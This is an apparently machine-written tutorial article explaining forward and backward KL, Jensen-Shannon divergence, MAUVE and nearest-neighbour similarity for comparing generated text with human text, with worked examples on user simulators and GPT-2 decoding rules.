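# Measuring how close generated text is to human text: MAUVE, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and nearest-neighbour similarity

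## Comparing a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts

Developers of language models often want to know how closely the models' stories, emails and simulated user messages in chatbot conversations resemble human writing. One family of measures compares a few thousand generated texts with a few thousand human texts and summarises the difference between the two collections as a single number, without scoring individual texts. Five such measures are common in current research: forward KL divergence, backward KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, MAUVE and nearest-neighbour similarity.

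For translation or summarisation, a program can compare the machine's output with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, point out that this does not work for open-ended writing, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. They instead compare the distribution of generated text with the distribution of human text.

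A distribution gives the probability of each text that a writer, or a population of writers, might produce. The distribution of human opening messages to a chatbot, for example, would give a probability to every possible message, from "hi" to a pasted page of homework. Researchers never see the full distribution, only a sample, which is a limited number of texts drawn from it. By convention, P stands for the human distribution and Q for the model's.

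### One message and a thousand messages

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. A developer might compare a thousand opening messages that real people typed to a chatbot with a thousand from the simulator. One of the simulated messages reads: "Hi! I'm working on a small Python project and could use some help reading a file. Thanks!" Some people do write like that, so a judge who saw only this message would accept it as human. The same judge would probably accept each of the other 999 too, if shown them one at a time.

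Now suppose that 600 of the simulated messages open with a greeting and close with thanks, while only 30 of the real ones do. Suppose also that many of the real messages are of kinds the simulator never produced, such as an error message with no question attached, "make it shorter" with no hint of what "it" is, or an exam question copied word for word. The simulator is clearly inaccurate, but the error is in how often each kind of message appears, so you can't find it in any single message.

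Judging texts one at a time can be too harsh as well as too lenient. For example, "Make it shorter" looks defective on its own, but people do send it, and a good simulator should send it about as often as they do.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice in their field, where human annotators or a language model rate simulated dialogues one by one for realism. They argue for a "distributional view" of real and simulated dialogues. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulator that keeps producing similar messages "may appear reasonable under isolated inspection" and still be a poor model of a population.

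Some automatic scores have the same weakness. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a generated text is to a fixed outside language model. Because it scores each text separately, a generator that wrote the same bland sentence a thousand times could score very well. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026), a comparison of ways to draw text from a language model, warns that low generative perplexity alone does not predict quality.

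### Coverage errors and invention errors

The two collections of messages can differ in two ways. A coverage error is a failure to produce what people produce, such as when people send bare error messages and the simulator never does. An invention error is an excess of what people rarely produce, such as when the simulator thanks the chatbot in advance twenty times as often as people do. Invention is a matter of degree, since real users also send greeting-and-thanks messages, just less often.

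*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the measure of that name, calls invention a Type I error and coverage a Type II error. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) calls them low precision and low recall.

Coverage error and invention error can differ greatly in size, even though the shares in each collection must add up to 100 per cent, so too little of one kind of text means too much of another. If a simulator never sends one kind of message that makes up a tenth of what real people send, but produces everything else in the right relative proportions, the share of every other kind rises by a ninth, which hardly anyone would notice. The coverage error is severe and the invention error is mild. If a simulator instead matches people perfectly nine times out of ten and types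 gibberish the tenth time, the coverage error is small, because it still produces everything people produce, only slightly less often, but all of the gibberish counts as invention error.

Pillutla and colleagues give repetitive text as a typical invention error. Coverage errors can come from the decoding rule, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into words. Some rules discard unlikely words at every step, which may make it impossible for the model to write a plausible human sentence.

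Whether an error matters depends on the purpose. Mehri and colleagues note that a developer stress-testing an assistant may prefer a simulator that sends rare or hostile messages far more often than real users do. A comparison with real users still counts these extra messages as invention.

### Why nobody can simply count the texts

Researchers can't compare the probabilities of texts under P and Q directly because they don't know the exact probability of every text under each. For example, they can't look up the chance that the next person to open a chatbot will type a given sentence. The model's probabilities are somewhat easier to get, since a language model computes them as it writes, but a developer who can reach the model only through a commercial service may receive just the texts.

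Training a second language model on human text and using its probabilities in place of the human ones is circular, as Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. A text generator is already an attempt to estimate the human distribution. If we think the generator under test is the best available estimate, we should also use it as the stand-in for P, and comparing it with itself guarantees a perfect score. A different stand-in avoids this, but its errors affect the result. A standard evaluation set is also too small to train a good stand-in from scratch, since it holds between one and ten thousand sentences.

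The remaining option is to count how often each outcome occurs, as one could to compare two dice, but there are too many possible texts for this to work. With a vocabulary of fifty thousand word pieces, a message of only twenty pieces can take about 10^94 forms. Nearly all of those are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any sample. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that real users phrase even the same request in many different ways.

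A typical message appears once in the real collection and not at all in the simulated one. Counting exact matches would find almost no overlap between the two, whether the simulator was excellent or terrible. It would also find almost none between messages from these thousand people and messages from another thousand, so it is useless as a measure of similarity.

Almost no text occurs twice, but near-duplicates can be common. Naous and colleagues found many in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, where users paste templates and resend requests. Removing the near-duplicates cut the number of English conversations by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336. These repeats do little to make exact counting workable, though, because a simulator would still have to produce the same wording.

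### From two piles of text to two histograms

The usual way to compare the two collections is to count how many texts of each kind they contain, following the procedure that Pillutla and colleagues set out in 2021 or a close variant of it.

There is no fixed number of texts to collect. *Walk fast but be careful* compared 1,024 generated texts per method with 2,048 human ones, while *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) generated 5,000 for each setting. The two collections also have to be comparable in subject. If the real users asked about code and the simulated ones about cooking, the collections would differ even if the simulator wrote exactly as people do. To avoid this, both Liu and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues use a language model to extract the user's goal from each real conversation, then give the simulator the same goal.

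A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents the text. Texts that the network treats as similar get embeddings that are close together. "Fix this code pls" and "can you debug this for me" share almost no words, but a decent network places them near each other. What counts as similar depends on the network and on what the researcher gives it. Mehri and colleagues first have a language model describe how the user behaves in a conversation, such as how complete the requests are or how polite the tone is, while leaving out the topic. They then embed that description instead of the conversation, so closeness reflects behaviour much more than subject matter.

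The standard way to group the embeddings is k-means, where k is the number of groups, or clusters, that the researcher chooses. The algorithm places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each text to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its texts. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher pools the human and machine texts first, because the two collections need the same clusters to be comparable. Mehri and colleagues, for example, pool 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations and use 500 clusters.

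The researcher calculates the fraction of human texts and the fraction of machine texts that fall in each cluster, which gives two histograms over the same clusters. In the running example, one cluster might hold bare error messages, with 14 per cent of the real messages and none of the simulated ones. Another might hold cheerful greetings, with 3 per cent of the real messages and 60 per cent of the simulated ones. Comparing the histograms reveals coverage errors and invention errors, which can't be seen in any single message.

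Forward KL, backward KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence and MAUVE each reduce the two histograms to one number. They differ in how much they penalise a model for missing kinds of text found in the human collection and for producing kinds not found there.

If the cluster for bare error messages contains no simulator messages, the simulator may never send them, or it may send one in five thousand and the sample was too small to catch it. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. A share of exactly zero can make a KL divergence infinite, so researchers often add a small amount to every cluster, a correction known as smoothing.

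Clustering makes the comparison more reliable but less detailed. Pimentel and colleagues explain that it is much easier to estimate the shares of a limited number of clusters than the probabilities of an endless number of texts. But all the texts inside one cluster count as the same text. If a simulator filled the "asks for help with code" cluster with five hundred copies of one sentence, the histogram would be the same as if it had written five hundred distinct requests. Using more clusters restores some of the detail, but with too many, each holds only a handful of texts, and the original problem of counting things that occur once returns.

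Where the boundaries between bins fall also matters. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making privacy-protected synthetic data, gives the example of a capital-gains column whose values run from 0 to 100,000, with 91 per cent of them zero. Dividing that range into a hundred equal bins puts the zeros in the same bin as every other value up to 1,000. Better methods use finer bins where the data is dense. K-means has some of this advantage, because it places its centres according to where the texts lie.

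### Measures that skip the clustering

Nearest-neighbour similarity needs only the embeddings, with no clusters to choose or empty bins to smooth. For each real message, the researcher finds the closest simulated message, records how close it is, and averages over all the real messages. Because the search runs only from real messages to simulated ones, a simulator could add many strange messages without lowering the score, as long as its other messages stayed close to the real ones.

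The other four measures need something to count, usually clusters. Words repeat even when texts do not, so *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) computes Jensen-Shannon divergence on the frequencies of single words. Liu and colleagues tag each user turn with labels, such as the kind of feedback it gives the chatbot, and compare how often each label occurs among real and simulated users, using a distance that is not one of the five measures above. Two Jensen-Shannon scores may therefore measure quite different things, if one compares vocabulary and the other compares clusters of meaning.

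KL divergence can also be estimated without bins. Pillutla and colleagues (2022) describe finding a text's closest neighbours in the pooled collection and counting how many are human and how many are generated. If nine in ten are human, people are probably much more likely than the model to write that sort of text. This method estimates relative probability, unlike nearest-neighbour similarity, which averages closeness. They also describe training a classifier to distinguish human from generated texts and using its confidence for the same purpose, but they still recommend clustering as the default.

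### Who uses these scores

MAUVE's original audience was developers of decoding methods, and they remain a large part of it. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) covers decoding rules from top-k sampling in 2018 to Min-k Sampling in 2026, and includes MAUVE among the established ways to evaluate open-ended text. Much of the recent work is on masked diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out text and fill in the words over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The designer chooses the order in which to fill in the blanks and whether to go back and revise. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models* reports MAUVE and generative perplexity for every fill-in method it tests, at every computing budget.

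Developers use simulated users to train and test chatbots, and a simulator that is politer, clearer and more patient than real people will make a chatbot look better than it is. Naous et al. and Liu et al. both warn of this. Kang et al. use MAUVE to compare simulated messages with human ones, and Mehri et al. use all five measures.

Finally, makers of synthetic data want a collection of artificial texts that can replace a real one, often because the real one is private. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* generates text under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the output. This doesn't ensure that the artificial texts resemble the originals, so the paper evaluates resemblance separately, using MAUVE and word-level Jensen-Shannon divergence among other measures. If the synthetic collection leaves out a type of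 document, whoever trains a model on it won't know from the data that the type exists, and if it contains documents that no one would write, the model will learn from those too.

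## The five measures, defined and worked by hand

Suppose people send a chatbot only three kinds of message: terse commands such as "fix this" (50 per cent), detailed questions (45 per cent) and effusive thanks (5 per cent). Two simulators try to imitate these users. Simulator N is narrow. Its messages are 90 per cent terse commands, 5 per cent detailed questions and 5 per cent thanks. Simulator X is inventive, in that it makes invention errors. It sends thanks 45 per cent of the time, nine times as often as people do, and sends the other two kinds less often than people do.

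| Kind of message | People (P) | Simulator N | Simulator X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse command | .50 | .90 | .30 |
| Detailed question | .45 | .05 | .25 |
| Effusive thanks | .05 | .05 | .45 |

The three kinds stand in for clusters, so each column is a histogram like those k-means produces from real texts. X's fault is plausible. When Mehri and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play users who wanted help with code, it tended to miss terse messages and overdo the gratitude. The shares here are exact, whereas shares estimated from real texts have sampling error. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

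### Forward and backward KL

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two histograms one kind at a time. Forward KL averages over what people write:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The sum runs over the kinds of message, i. For each kind, divide the human share by the model's share, take the logarithm, and multiply by the human share. The logarithm is positive where people write more of that kind than the model does, zero where the shares match, and negative where the model writes more. For the two simulators:

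N: .50 · ln(.50/.90) + .45 · ln(.45/.05) + .05 · ln(.05/.05) = −.294 + .989 + 0 = .695

X: .50 · ln(.50/.30) + .45 · ln(.45/.25) + .05 · ln(.05/.45) = .255 + .265 − .110 = .410

N's forward KL comes entirely from the detailed questions. People ask them nine times as often as N does, which makes the logarithm large, and they make up 45 per cent of human messages, so its weight is large too. X gives thanks nine times as often as people do, but there the logarithm is negative and the weight is only .05. X's forward KL comes instead from its moderate shortage of the other two kinds of message. This is why forward KL is usually read as a measure of coverage error.

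KL is never negative, although individual terms can be. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, the sum Σ P(i) · ln(Q(i)/P(i)) is never more than Σ (Q(i) − P(i)), which is zero. The first sum is minus the KL, so the KL is at least zero. It equals zero only when P(i) = Q(i) for every i.

Raising e to the power −.695 gives .50, so N assigns a human message, on a geometric average, half the probability that people give it. For X the figure is about two thirds.

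Backward KL swaps the roles and averages over what the model writes:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(i) · ln( Q(i) / P(i) )

N: .90 · ln(.90/.50) + .05 · ln(.05/.45) + .05 · ln(.05/.05) = .529 − .110 + 0 = .419

X: .30 · ln(.30/.50) + .25 · ln(.25/.45) + .45 · ln(.45/.05) = −.153 − .147 + .989 = .689

The .989 term that raised N's forward KL now raises X's backward KL, because 45 per cent of X's messages are of a kind that people send 5 per cent of the time. N's missing questions have little effect, since backward KL weights each kind of message by how often the model writes it, and N almost never writes questions. Backward KL therefore mostly measures invention error, and it puts N closer to people, whereas forward KL puts X closer. Forward KL matters more to a developer who worries about leaving kinds of user untested, and backward KL matters more to one who worries about training a chatbot on unrealistic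 flattery.

Forward and backward KL each respond to both kinds of error. N's backward KL is .419 even though N writes nothing that people don't, because it replaces the questions it leaves out with terse commands, which make up 90 per cent of its output instead of 50. Similarly, X's forward KL is .410 because its surplus of thanks creates shortages elsewhere. Comparing the two directions therefore shows more about the type of error than either number does alone.

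Forward KL also has a close relative that language modellers have used for decades. Pimentel and colleagues set out the link:

KL(P||Q) = −Σ P(i) · ln Q(i) − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(i) · ln P(i)

The first part is the cross-entropy of human text under the model, and H(P) is the entropy of the human distribution, .856 in the example. H(P) is the same for every model, so ranking models by forward KL gives the same order as ranking them by cross-entropy or by its exponential, the perplexity of human text under the model (not generative perplexity). Cross-entropy can't replace backward KL for ranking in this way, because the entropy subtracted is the model's own, which differs between models (.394 for N and 1.067 for X).

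Both KLs also depend on how finely the researcher divides the texts. Pimentel and colleagues show that the KL between cluster shares can never exceed the KL between the distributions of the texts themselves. Likewise, merging two clusters can never raise the KL. If detailed questions and thanks fell into a single cluster, the human shares would be .50 and .50, N's .90 and .10, and X's .30 and .70. N's forward KL would drop from .695 to .511. X's forward KL would drop from .410 to .087, and its backward KL from .689 to .082. X would then look almost human, because its surplus of thanks would offset its missing questions within the merged cluster.

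### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, compares each distribution with the midpoint between them instead of with the other one:

M = ½ (P + Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P||M) + ½ · KL(Q||M)

For N, the midpoint is (.70, .25, .05). The KL from P to it is .096 and the KL from N to it is .146, so JS is .121. For X, the midpoint is (.40, .35, .25), the corresponding KLs are .144 and .094, and JS is .119. The two simulators have almost the same JS, although forward and backward KL separated them sharply.

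N and X score almost the same because each has one kind of message on which the shares are .45 and .05, and that kind contributes .092 to the JS. For N it is the detailed questions, and the terse commands add .029. For X it is the thanks, and the other two kinds add .027 between them. JS is symmetric, so it doesn't matter whether people or the simulator have the larger share. A developer who sees a JS of .12 therefore knows that something is wrong, but not whether the simulator produces too much or too little of a given kind of message.

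The midpoint also limits JS to at most ln 2, or .693. M(i) is at least half of P(i), so the ratio P(i)/M(i) never exceeds 2 and its logarithm never exceeds ln 2. The same holds for Q, and JS is an average of these logarithms. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives this proof with logarithms to base 2, for which the maximum is 1. JS reaches its maximum only when the two distributions do not overlap. The base matters when comparing papers, since N's JS of .121 in natural logarithms becomes .175 in base 2.

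According to *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010), the older way to make KL symmetric was to add its two directions together. This sum, called the Jeffreys divergence, has no upper limit, and Lin introduced JS in 1991 to get round this. The square root of JS is also a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Neither direction of KL has that property.

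JS and the two KLs are tied together by an inequality:

JS(P, Q) ≤ ¼ · ( KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) )

The proof takes two lines:

1. An arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, so M(i) ≥ √(P(i)·Q(i)), and therefore ln(P(i)/M(i)) ≤ ½ · ln(P(i)/Q(i)).
2. Weighting by P(i) and summing gives KL(P||M) ≤ ½ · KL(P||Q); the same step with P and Q exchanged gives KL(Q||M) ≤ ½ · KL(Q||P); and averaging the two gives the result.

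*Mathematical inequalities for some divergences* (2011) uses the same argument, through the two means, for a wider family of divergences. In the example, the quarter-sums are .279 for N and .275 for X, more than twice the JS values of .121 and .119.

The two-line proof's bound, 25 per cent of KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P), is true but loose. *Bounds on Non-Symmetric Divergence Measures in Terms of Symmetric Divergence Measures* proves that KL(P||M) is at most 4/27 of that sum, and exchanging P and Q gives the same limit for KL(Q||M). JS is the average of KL(P||M) and KL(Q||M), so it is also at most 4/27 of the sum, or about 15 per cent. Here it is about 11 per cent for both simulators.

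The quarter-sum inequality can be used to check published results. If a paper reports forward KL, backward KL and JS for the same two histograms, with the same logarithm base and smoothing, JS can be at most half the average of the two KLs. If JS is higher, the three scores can't all have come from one pair of histograms by the standard formulas.

### Shares of zero, and smoothing

If N is narrower still and never asks a detailed question, its shares become (.95, 0, .05). The second term of forward KL is then .45 · ln(.45/0), which is infinite, so the total is infinite too. A zero has this effect only in the denominator. When the zero belongs to the weighting distribution, the term counts as zero by convention, so this simulator's backward KL is finite, at .610. JS is also finite, at .191, because the midpoint share for detailed questions is .225, half the human share.

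Forward and backward KL can differ greatly, as they do for two simulators from the earlier discussion of coverage and invention. The simulator that omits a tenth of what people send has an infinite forward KL and a backward KL of ln(10/9), or .105. The one that types gibberish a tenth of the time has a forward KL of .105 and an infinite backward KL. JS is .036 for both.

Zeros are common in practice, either because the model never writes a kind of text or because the sample missed it. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a neural language model by itself gives every possible text some probability, so forward KL on the texts themselves is finite. It becomes infinite when a decoding rule cuts some of those texts out, even though the generator may be very good.

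The standard smoothing formula, which Pillutla and colleagues give, adds a constant b to the count in every cluster and rescales:

smoothed share = (count + b) / (n + k · b)

Here n is the number of texts and k the number of clusters. Setting b to 1 gives Laplace smoothing, and setting it to ½ gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov version. Suppose that the narrower simulator and the human users each supplied 1,000 messages. The simulator's counts are 950, 0 and 50, and the human counts are 500, 450 and 50. Smoothing both histograms gives these results:

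| Constant b | Simulator's smoothed share of detailed questions | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0010 | 2.43 |
| ½ | .0005 | 2.74 |
| ⅓ | .0003 | 2.92 |

Forward KL is finite again, but its value depends heavily on b, which the researcher chose. It also depends on sample size. With ten times as many messages, the same proportions and b = ½, forward KL rises to 3.78, because the added half-message is a smaller share of the total. In effect, smoothing replaces infinity with roughly the largest value a sample of this size can show. Two forward KLs are comparable only if the researcher smoothed both in the same way and used samples of the same size. Smoothing barely changes JS, which moves from .191 to .190 with b = ½.

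Smoothing has little effect when the histograms have no zeros. For the original N, with 1,000 messages and b = ½, forward KL goes from .695 to .691. A small drop is typical, because adding the same constant to every cluster pulls both histograms towards equal shares, and so usually towards each other. The pull is stronger with many clusters. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, b = 1 adds 500 imaginary texts, about 9 per cent of the smoothed total, and b = ½ adds 250. Mehri and colleagues set the constant to 1/k, which adds one imaginary text in total.

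Pillutla and colleagues tested several kinds of smoothing on artificial distributions whose true divergence they knew. They measured the error on a relative of JS that averages over many mixtures of P and Q, so their results don't carry over directly to KL. Smoothing reduced the error markedly when the number of clusters was close to the number of texts. No single method was best for every shape of distribution, and they suggest b = ½ as a rule of thumb. They also cite a result that no estimator of KL from samples can keep its worst-case error finite over all possible pairs of distributions, because a sample can't rule out a tiny share that would send the true KL towards infinity.

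### MAUVE

JS compares P and Q with one mixture of the two, and MAUVE compares them with every mixture. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, define

R = λ · P + (1 − λ) · Q

When λ = ½, the mixture R is the midpoint M. R approaches the human distribution P as λ approaches 1, and the model's distribution Q as λ approaches 0. Each mixture gives two divergences, KL(Q||R) and KL(P||R). Pillutla and colleagues treat the first as a softened version of invention error and the second as a softened version of coverage error. Both are finite without smoothing, for the same reason that JS is bounded. R is at least λ times P, so KL(P||R) is at most ln(1/λ). Likewise, KL(Q||R) is at most ln(1/(1 − λ)).

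Each mixture then supplies one point on a graph:

( exp(−c · KL(Q||R)), exp(−c · KL(P||R)) )

The exponential turns a divergence of zero into 1 and a very large divergence into nearly 0, so every point lies inside a square with sides of length 1. The constant c sets how fast the fall is, and the usual value is 5. At λ = ½ the calculation can reuse the numbers behind JS. For N, KL(N||M) is .146 and KL(P||M) is .096, so the point is (exp(−5 × .146), exp(−5 × .096)), or (.483, .618) before rounding the inputs. For X it is (.625, .486). Repeating this for other values of λ traces out a curve:

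| λ | Point for N | Point for X |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | (1, .031) | (1, .129) |
| .2 | (.835, .211) | (.935, .234) |
| .5 | (.483, .618) | (.625, .486) |
| .8 | (.228, .933) | (.216, .836) |
| near 1 | (.123, 1) | (.032, 1) |

MAUVE is the area under this curve after adding the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) at its ends. A computer approximates the area by adding up thin strips over a grid of λ values. MAUVE is about .588 for N and .595 for X, where 1 would mean that the simulator matched people exactly. X is slightly closer to people, as it was with JS, but the gap is again too small to mean much.

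Forward KL, backward KL and JS can all be computed from points on the curve. When λ is near 0, the mixture is the model's own distribution, so the first coordinate is 1 and the second is exp(−c · KL(P||Q)). For N the second coordinate is .031, and with c = 5 the forward KL is −ln(.031)/5 = .695. When λ is near 1, the second coordinate is 1 and the first is exp(−c · KL(Q||P)). For N the first coordinate is .123, so the backward KL is −ln(.123)/5 = .419. At λ = ½ the product of the two coordinates is exp(−2c · JS), so the JS for N is −ln(.483 × .618)/10 = .121.

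That product is the area of the rectangle between the origin and the middle point. The rectangle fits under the curve, so MAUVE is at least exp(−2c · JS), which is .298 for N and .304 for X. This is one reason to expect JS and MAUVE to agree more often than either agrees with a single direction of KL.

The middle of the curve doesn't reliably show the type of error, though. N's problem is coverage, and its forward KL is larger than its backward KL. Yet at λ = ½ its softened coverage error (.096) is smaller than its softened invention error (.146), and X's figures are reversed in the same way. This happens because half of the midpoint mixture M is human text. M therefore contains plenty of detailed questions, and N's ninefold shortage of them shrinks to a ratio of 1.8 between P and M. N's excess of terse commands shrinks much less. The two ends of the curve, where the mixtures become P and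 Q, do show whether the error is one of coverage or invention.

There is a reason for using mixtures of P and Q and not some other set of reference distributions. Pillutla and colleagues prove that no distribution is closer to both P and Q than a mixture is. For any candidate distribution S,

λ · KL(P||S) + (1 − λ) · KL(Q||S) = λ · KL(P||R) + (1 − λ) · KL(Q||R) + KL(R||S)

The last term is never negative, so replacing R with any other distribution raises the weighted total. The curve therefore shows the best available trade-off between the two errors, and any other reference distribution would give a point on or below it.

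MAUVE is symmetric. Exchanging P and Q reflects the curve in the diagonal and leaves the area unchanged, so MAUVE, like JS, doesn't show which error a model makes. It equals 1 only when P and Q are identical, and its minimum is slightly above 0. If P and Q don't overlap, KL(P||R) is exactly ln(1/λ) and the point at λ is ((1 − λ)^c, λ^c). With c = 5 the area under that curve is 1/252, or about .004. No pair of distributions can score lower, because every other curve lies on or above this one. A MAUVE of .005 therefore means that the two histograms are almost completely separate.

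The constant c strongly affects the score. With c = 1, N and X both score about .97, which looks like a near-perfect match, and with c = 5 they score about .59. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gave readable values for both good and bad generators. They argue that c changes the scores but never the order of two models, because the exponential always falls as its input rises. This holds when one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere. N's and X's curves cross (N is higher at the left end, X at the right), and for crossing curves the order of the areas can depend on c. Here X keeps its small lead at both c = 1 and c = 5. MAUVE scores from papers that used different values of c are not comparable.

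### Nearest-neighbour similarity

Nearest-neighbour similarity, NN, uses cosine similarity as its measure of closeness. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. For human texts h₁ to hₙ and machine texts m₁, m₂ and so on,

NN = (1/n) · Σ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, mⱼ)

The maximum picks out the machine text closest to each human one.

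Suppose three human messages have two-dimensional embeddings pointing at 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and two simulated messages have embeddings at 0 and 60 degrees. The human message at 0 degrees has an exact match, so its similarity is 1. The one at 30 degrees is 30 degrees from both simulated messages, so its similarity is cos 30° = .866. The one at 90 degrees is 30 degrees from the nearest simulated message, at 60 degrees, so its similarity is also .866. NN is the mean of the three, (1 + .866 + .866)/3 = .911.

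Starting from the simulated messages instead gives a different answer. The simulated message at 0 degrees has an exact human match, and the one at 60 degrees is 30 degrees from its nearest human message, so the average is (1 + .866)/2 = .933. So the order of the two sets matters for NN, as it does for KL. Mehri and colleagues use the version that starts from the human texts. It measures coverage, so it falls when people write things that have no close counterpart among the simulated texts.

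NN barely detects simulated messages that are unlike anything people send. If we add a third simulated message at 180 degrees, a piece of gibberish, the human messages keep their nearest neighbours and NN stays at .911. The swapped version averages over the simulated messages, so it drops from .933 to .622, because the gibberish has a similarity of 0 to its closest human message, the one at 90 degrees.

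Adding machine texts can never lower NN, because each human text's highest similarity can only stay the same or rise, and NN is the average of these values. For example, a third simulated message at 90 degrees would exactly match the human message there and raise NN from .911 to .955. A developer could therefore raise a simulator's score by generating more messages without improving the simulator. Two NN scores are comparable only when the number of machine texts is the same.

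NN also ignores how often the model produces each kind of text. If the simulator sent its message at 0 degrees a thousand times and its message at 60 degrees once, NN would still be .911. The human proportions do affect NN, because it is an average over the human texts.

NN therefore cannot distinguish the two simulators in the example of terse commands, detailed questions and thanks. Suppose that all messages of one kind have the same embedding. N and X each produce some messages of every kind, so every human message has the same embedding as some message from each simulator, and both simulators score 1. N's ninefold shortage of detailed questions and X's ninefold surplus of thanks do not affect the score.

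NN falls only when a kind of message disappears altogether, and then only slightly. For the simulator with shares (.95, 0, .05), the 45 per cent of human messages that are detailed questions are matched to the closest message of another kind. If that message has a cosine similarity of .8, NN is .55 × 1 + .45 × .8 = .91. Forward KL for the same simulator is infinite without smoothing, because it ignores how close the clusters are to each other, whereas NN counts a nearby message as a partial match.

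## GPT-2 and its decoding rules: the experiment that introduced MAUVE

When Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021, they had no true distance between human and machine text to check it against, so they used cases where earlier research had already settled which texts were better. A sound measure should give a model a lower score when it uses a bad decoding rule, when it is smaller, and when it writes for longer. They also paid readers to compare the texts and checked whether MAUVE ranked the systems in the same order as the readers. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in small, medium, large and XL sizes.

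### Greedy decoding, ancestral sampling and nucleus sampling

GPT-2 generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to pick the next one. Suppose that after "She put the kettle on the" the model gives "stove" a probability of .50, "table" .20, "counter" .14 and "hob" .08, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining .08.

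Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes "stove". Ancestral sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "stove" half the time and one of the many unlikely tokens about one time in twelve. Nucleus sampling also draws at random, but only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, a threshold the researcher sets. With p = .9, the top three tokens reach only .84, so the group also includes "hob", which brings the total to .92. Nucleus sampling discards the other tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by .92, which raises "stove" to .54.

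Greedy decoding gets stuck in loops. Given the opening of a blog post about sorting a stash of fabric, GPT-2 repeated "I like to use a small, sharp knife" until it reached the length limit.

Ancestral sampling sometimes draws tokens from the tail of the distribution, where the model's estimates are probably least accurate. At a rate of one token in twelve, a thousand-token text contains about eighty of these tokens, and each becomes part of the context for everything after it. The model learned from contexts that people wrote, so its predictions get worse as its own text drifts away from them. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail to prevent this, but it introduces some coverage error because people do sometimes choose unlikely words.

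Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in a 2020 paper. By the time of the MAUVE study, research had found that ancestral sampling produced better open-ended writing than greedy decoding, and that nucleus sampling with a suitable p was better than both.

### Why perplexity was not enough

The standard score for a language model is test-set perplexity, which measures how predictable human text is to the model and, like forward KL, mostly reflects coverage error. It involves no generated text, so it does not penalize a model that gets stuck in repetitive loops whenever it generates text.

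Test-set perplexity also becomes infinite under nucleus sampling, because a single discarded token gives the whole text zero probability. If one human token in twelve falls outside the nucleus, as the kettle example implies, almost every article of several hundred words contains at least one such token.

Martins and colleagues had proposed replacements for perplexity in 2020 that stay finite. One, ε-perplexity, smooths the probabilities so that none is zero. Another, a token-level JS score, uses the same formula as JS on cluster histograms but compares different distributions. At each position in a human text, it takes the model's next-token probabilities, after the decoding rule has changed them, and computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence from a distribution with all its weight on the token that the person wrote. Like perplexity, it doesn't use generated text.

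Generative perplexity scores the generated texts instead. If G is the distribution of the outside model that acts as judge, and we leave aside the division by text length, the logarithm of the score is a cross-entropy that splits in two:

−Σ Q(x) · ln G(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q||G)

The formula for generative perplexity does not include the human distribution P. Because H(Q) is the generator's own entropy, a generator can lower its generative perplexity either by moving closer to the judge or by becoming less varied. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second effect by taking 3,000 real web texts and replacing a growing share of them with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9 as the collection became one repeated text.

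Pillutla and colleagues used a more careful version, scoring each system by how far its perplexity was from that of human text, which was 12.6 under the same judge, GPT-2 Large. Text could therefore lose marks for being either too predictable or too unpredictable. To show that bad text can still match the human perplexity, they built an adversarial decoder. It picks the first 15 per cent of the tokens at random, then chooses each remaining token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human value. The output is gibberish with a generative perplexity of 12.55.

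### The design and the scores

The study covered three kinds of writing, with 5,000 generated texts for each system:

| Kind of text | Model | Prompt | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | GPT-2, four sizes | First 35 tokens of a web page | 1,024 tokens (about 750 words) |
| News | Grover, a model built to write news, several sizes | Headline, date, author and outlet | 1,024 tokens |
| Stories | GPT-2 medium, with further training on stories | First 50 tokens of a story | 512 tokens |

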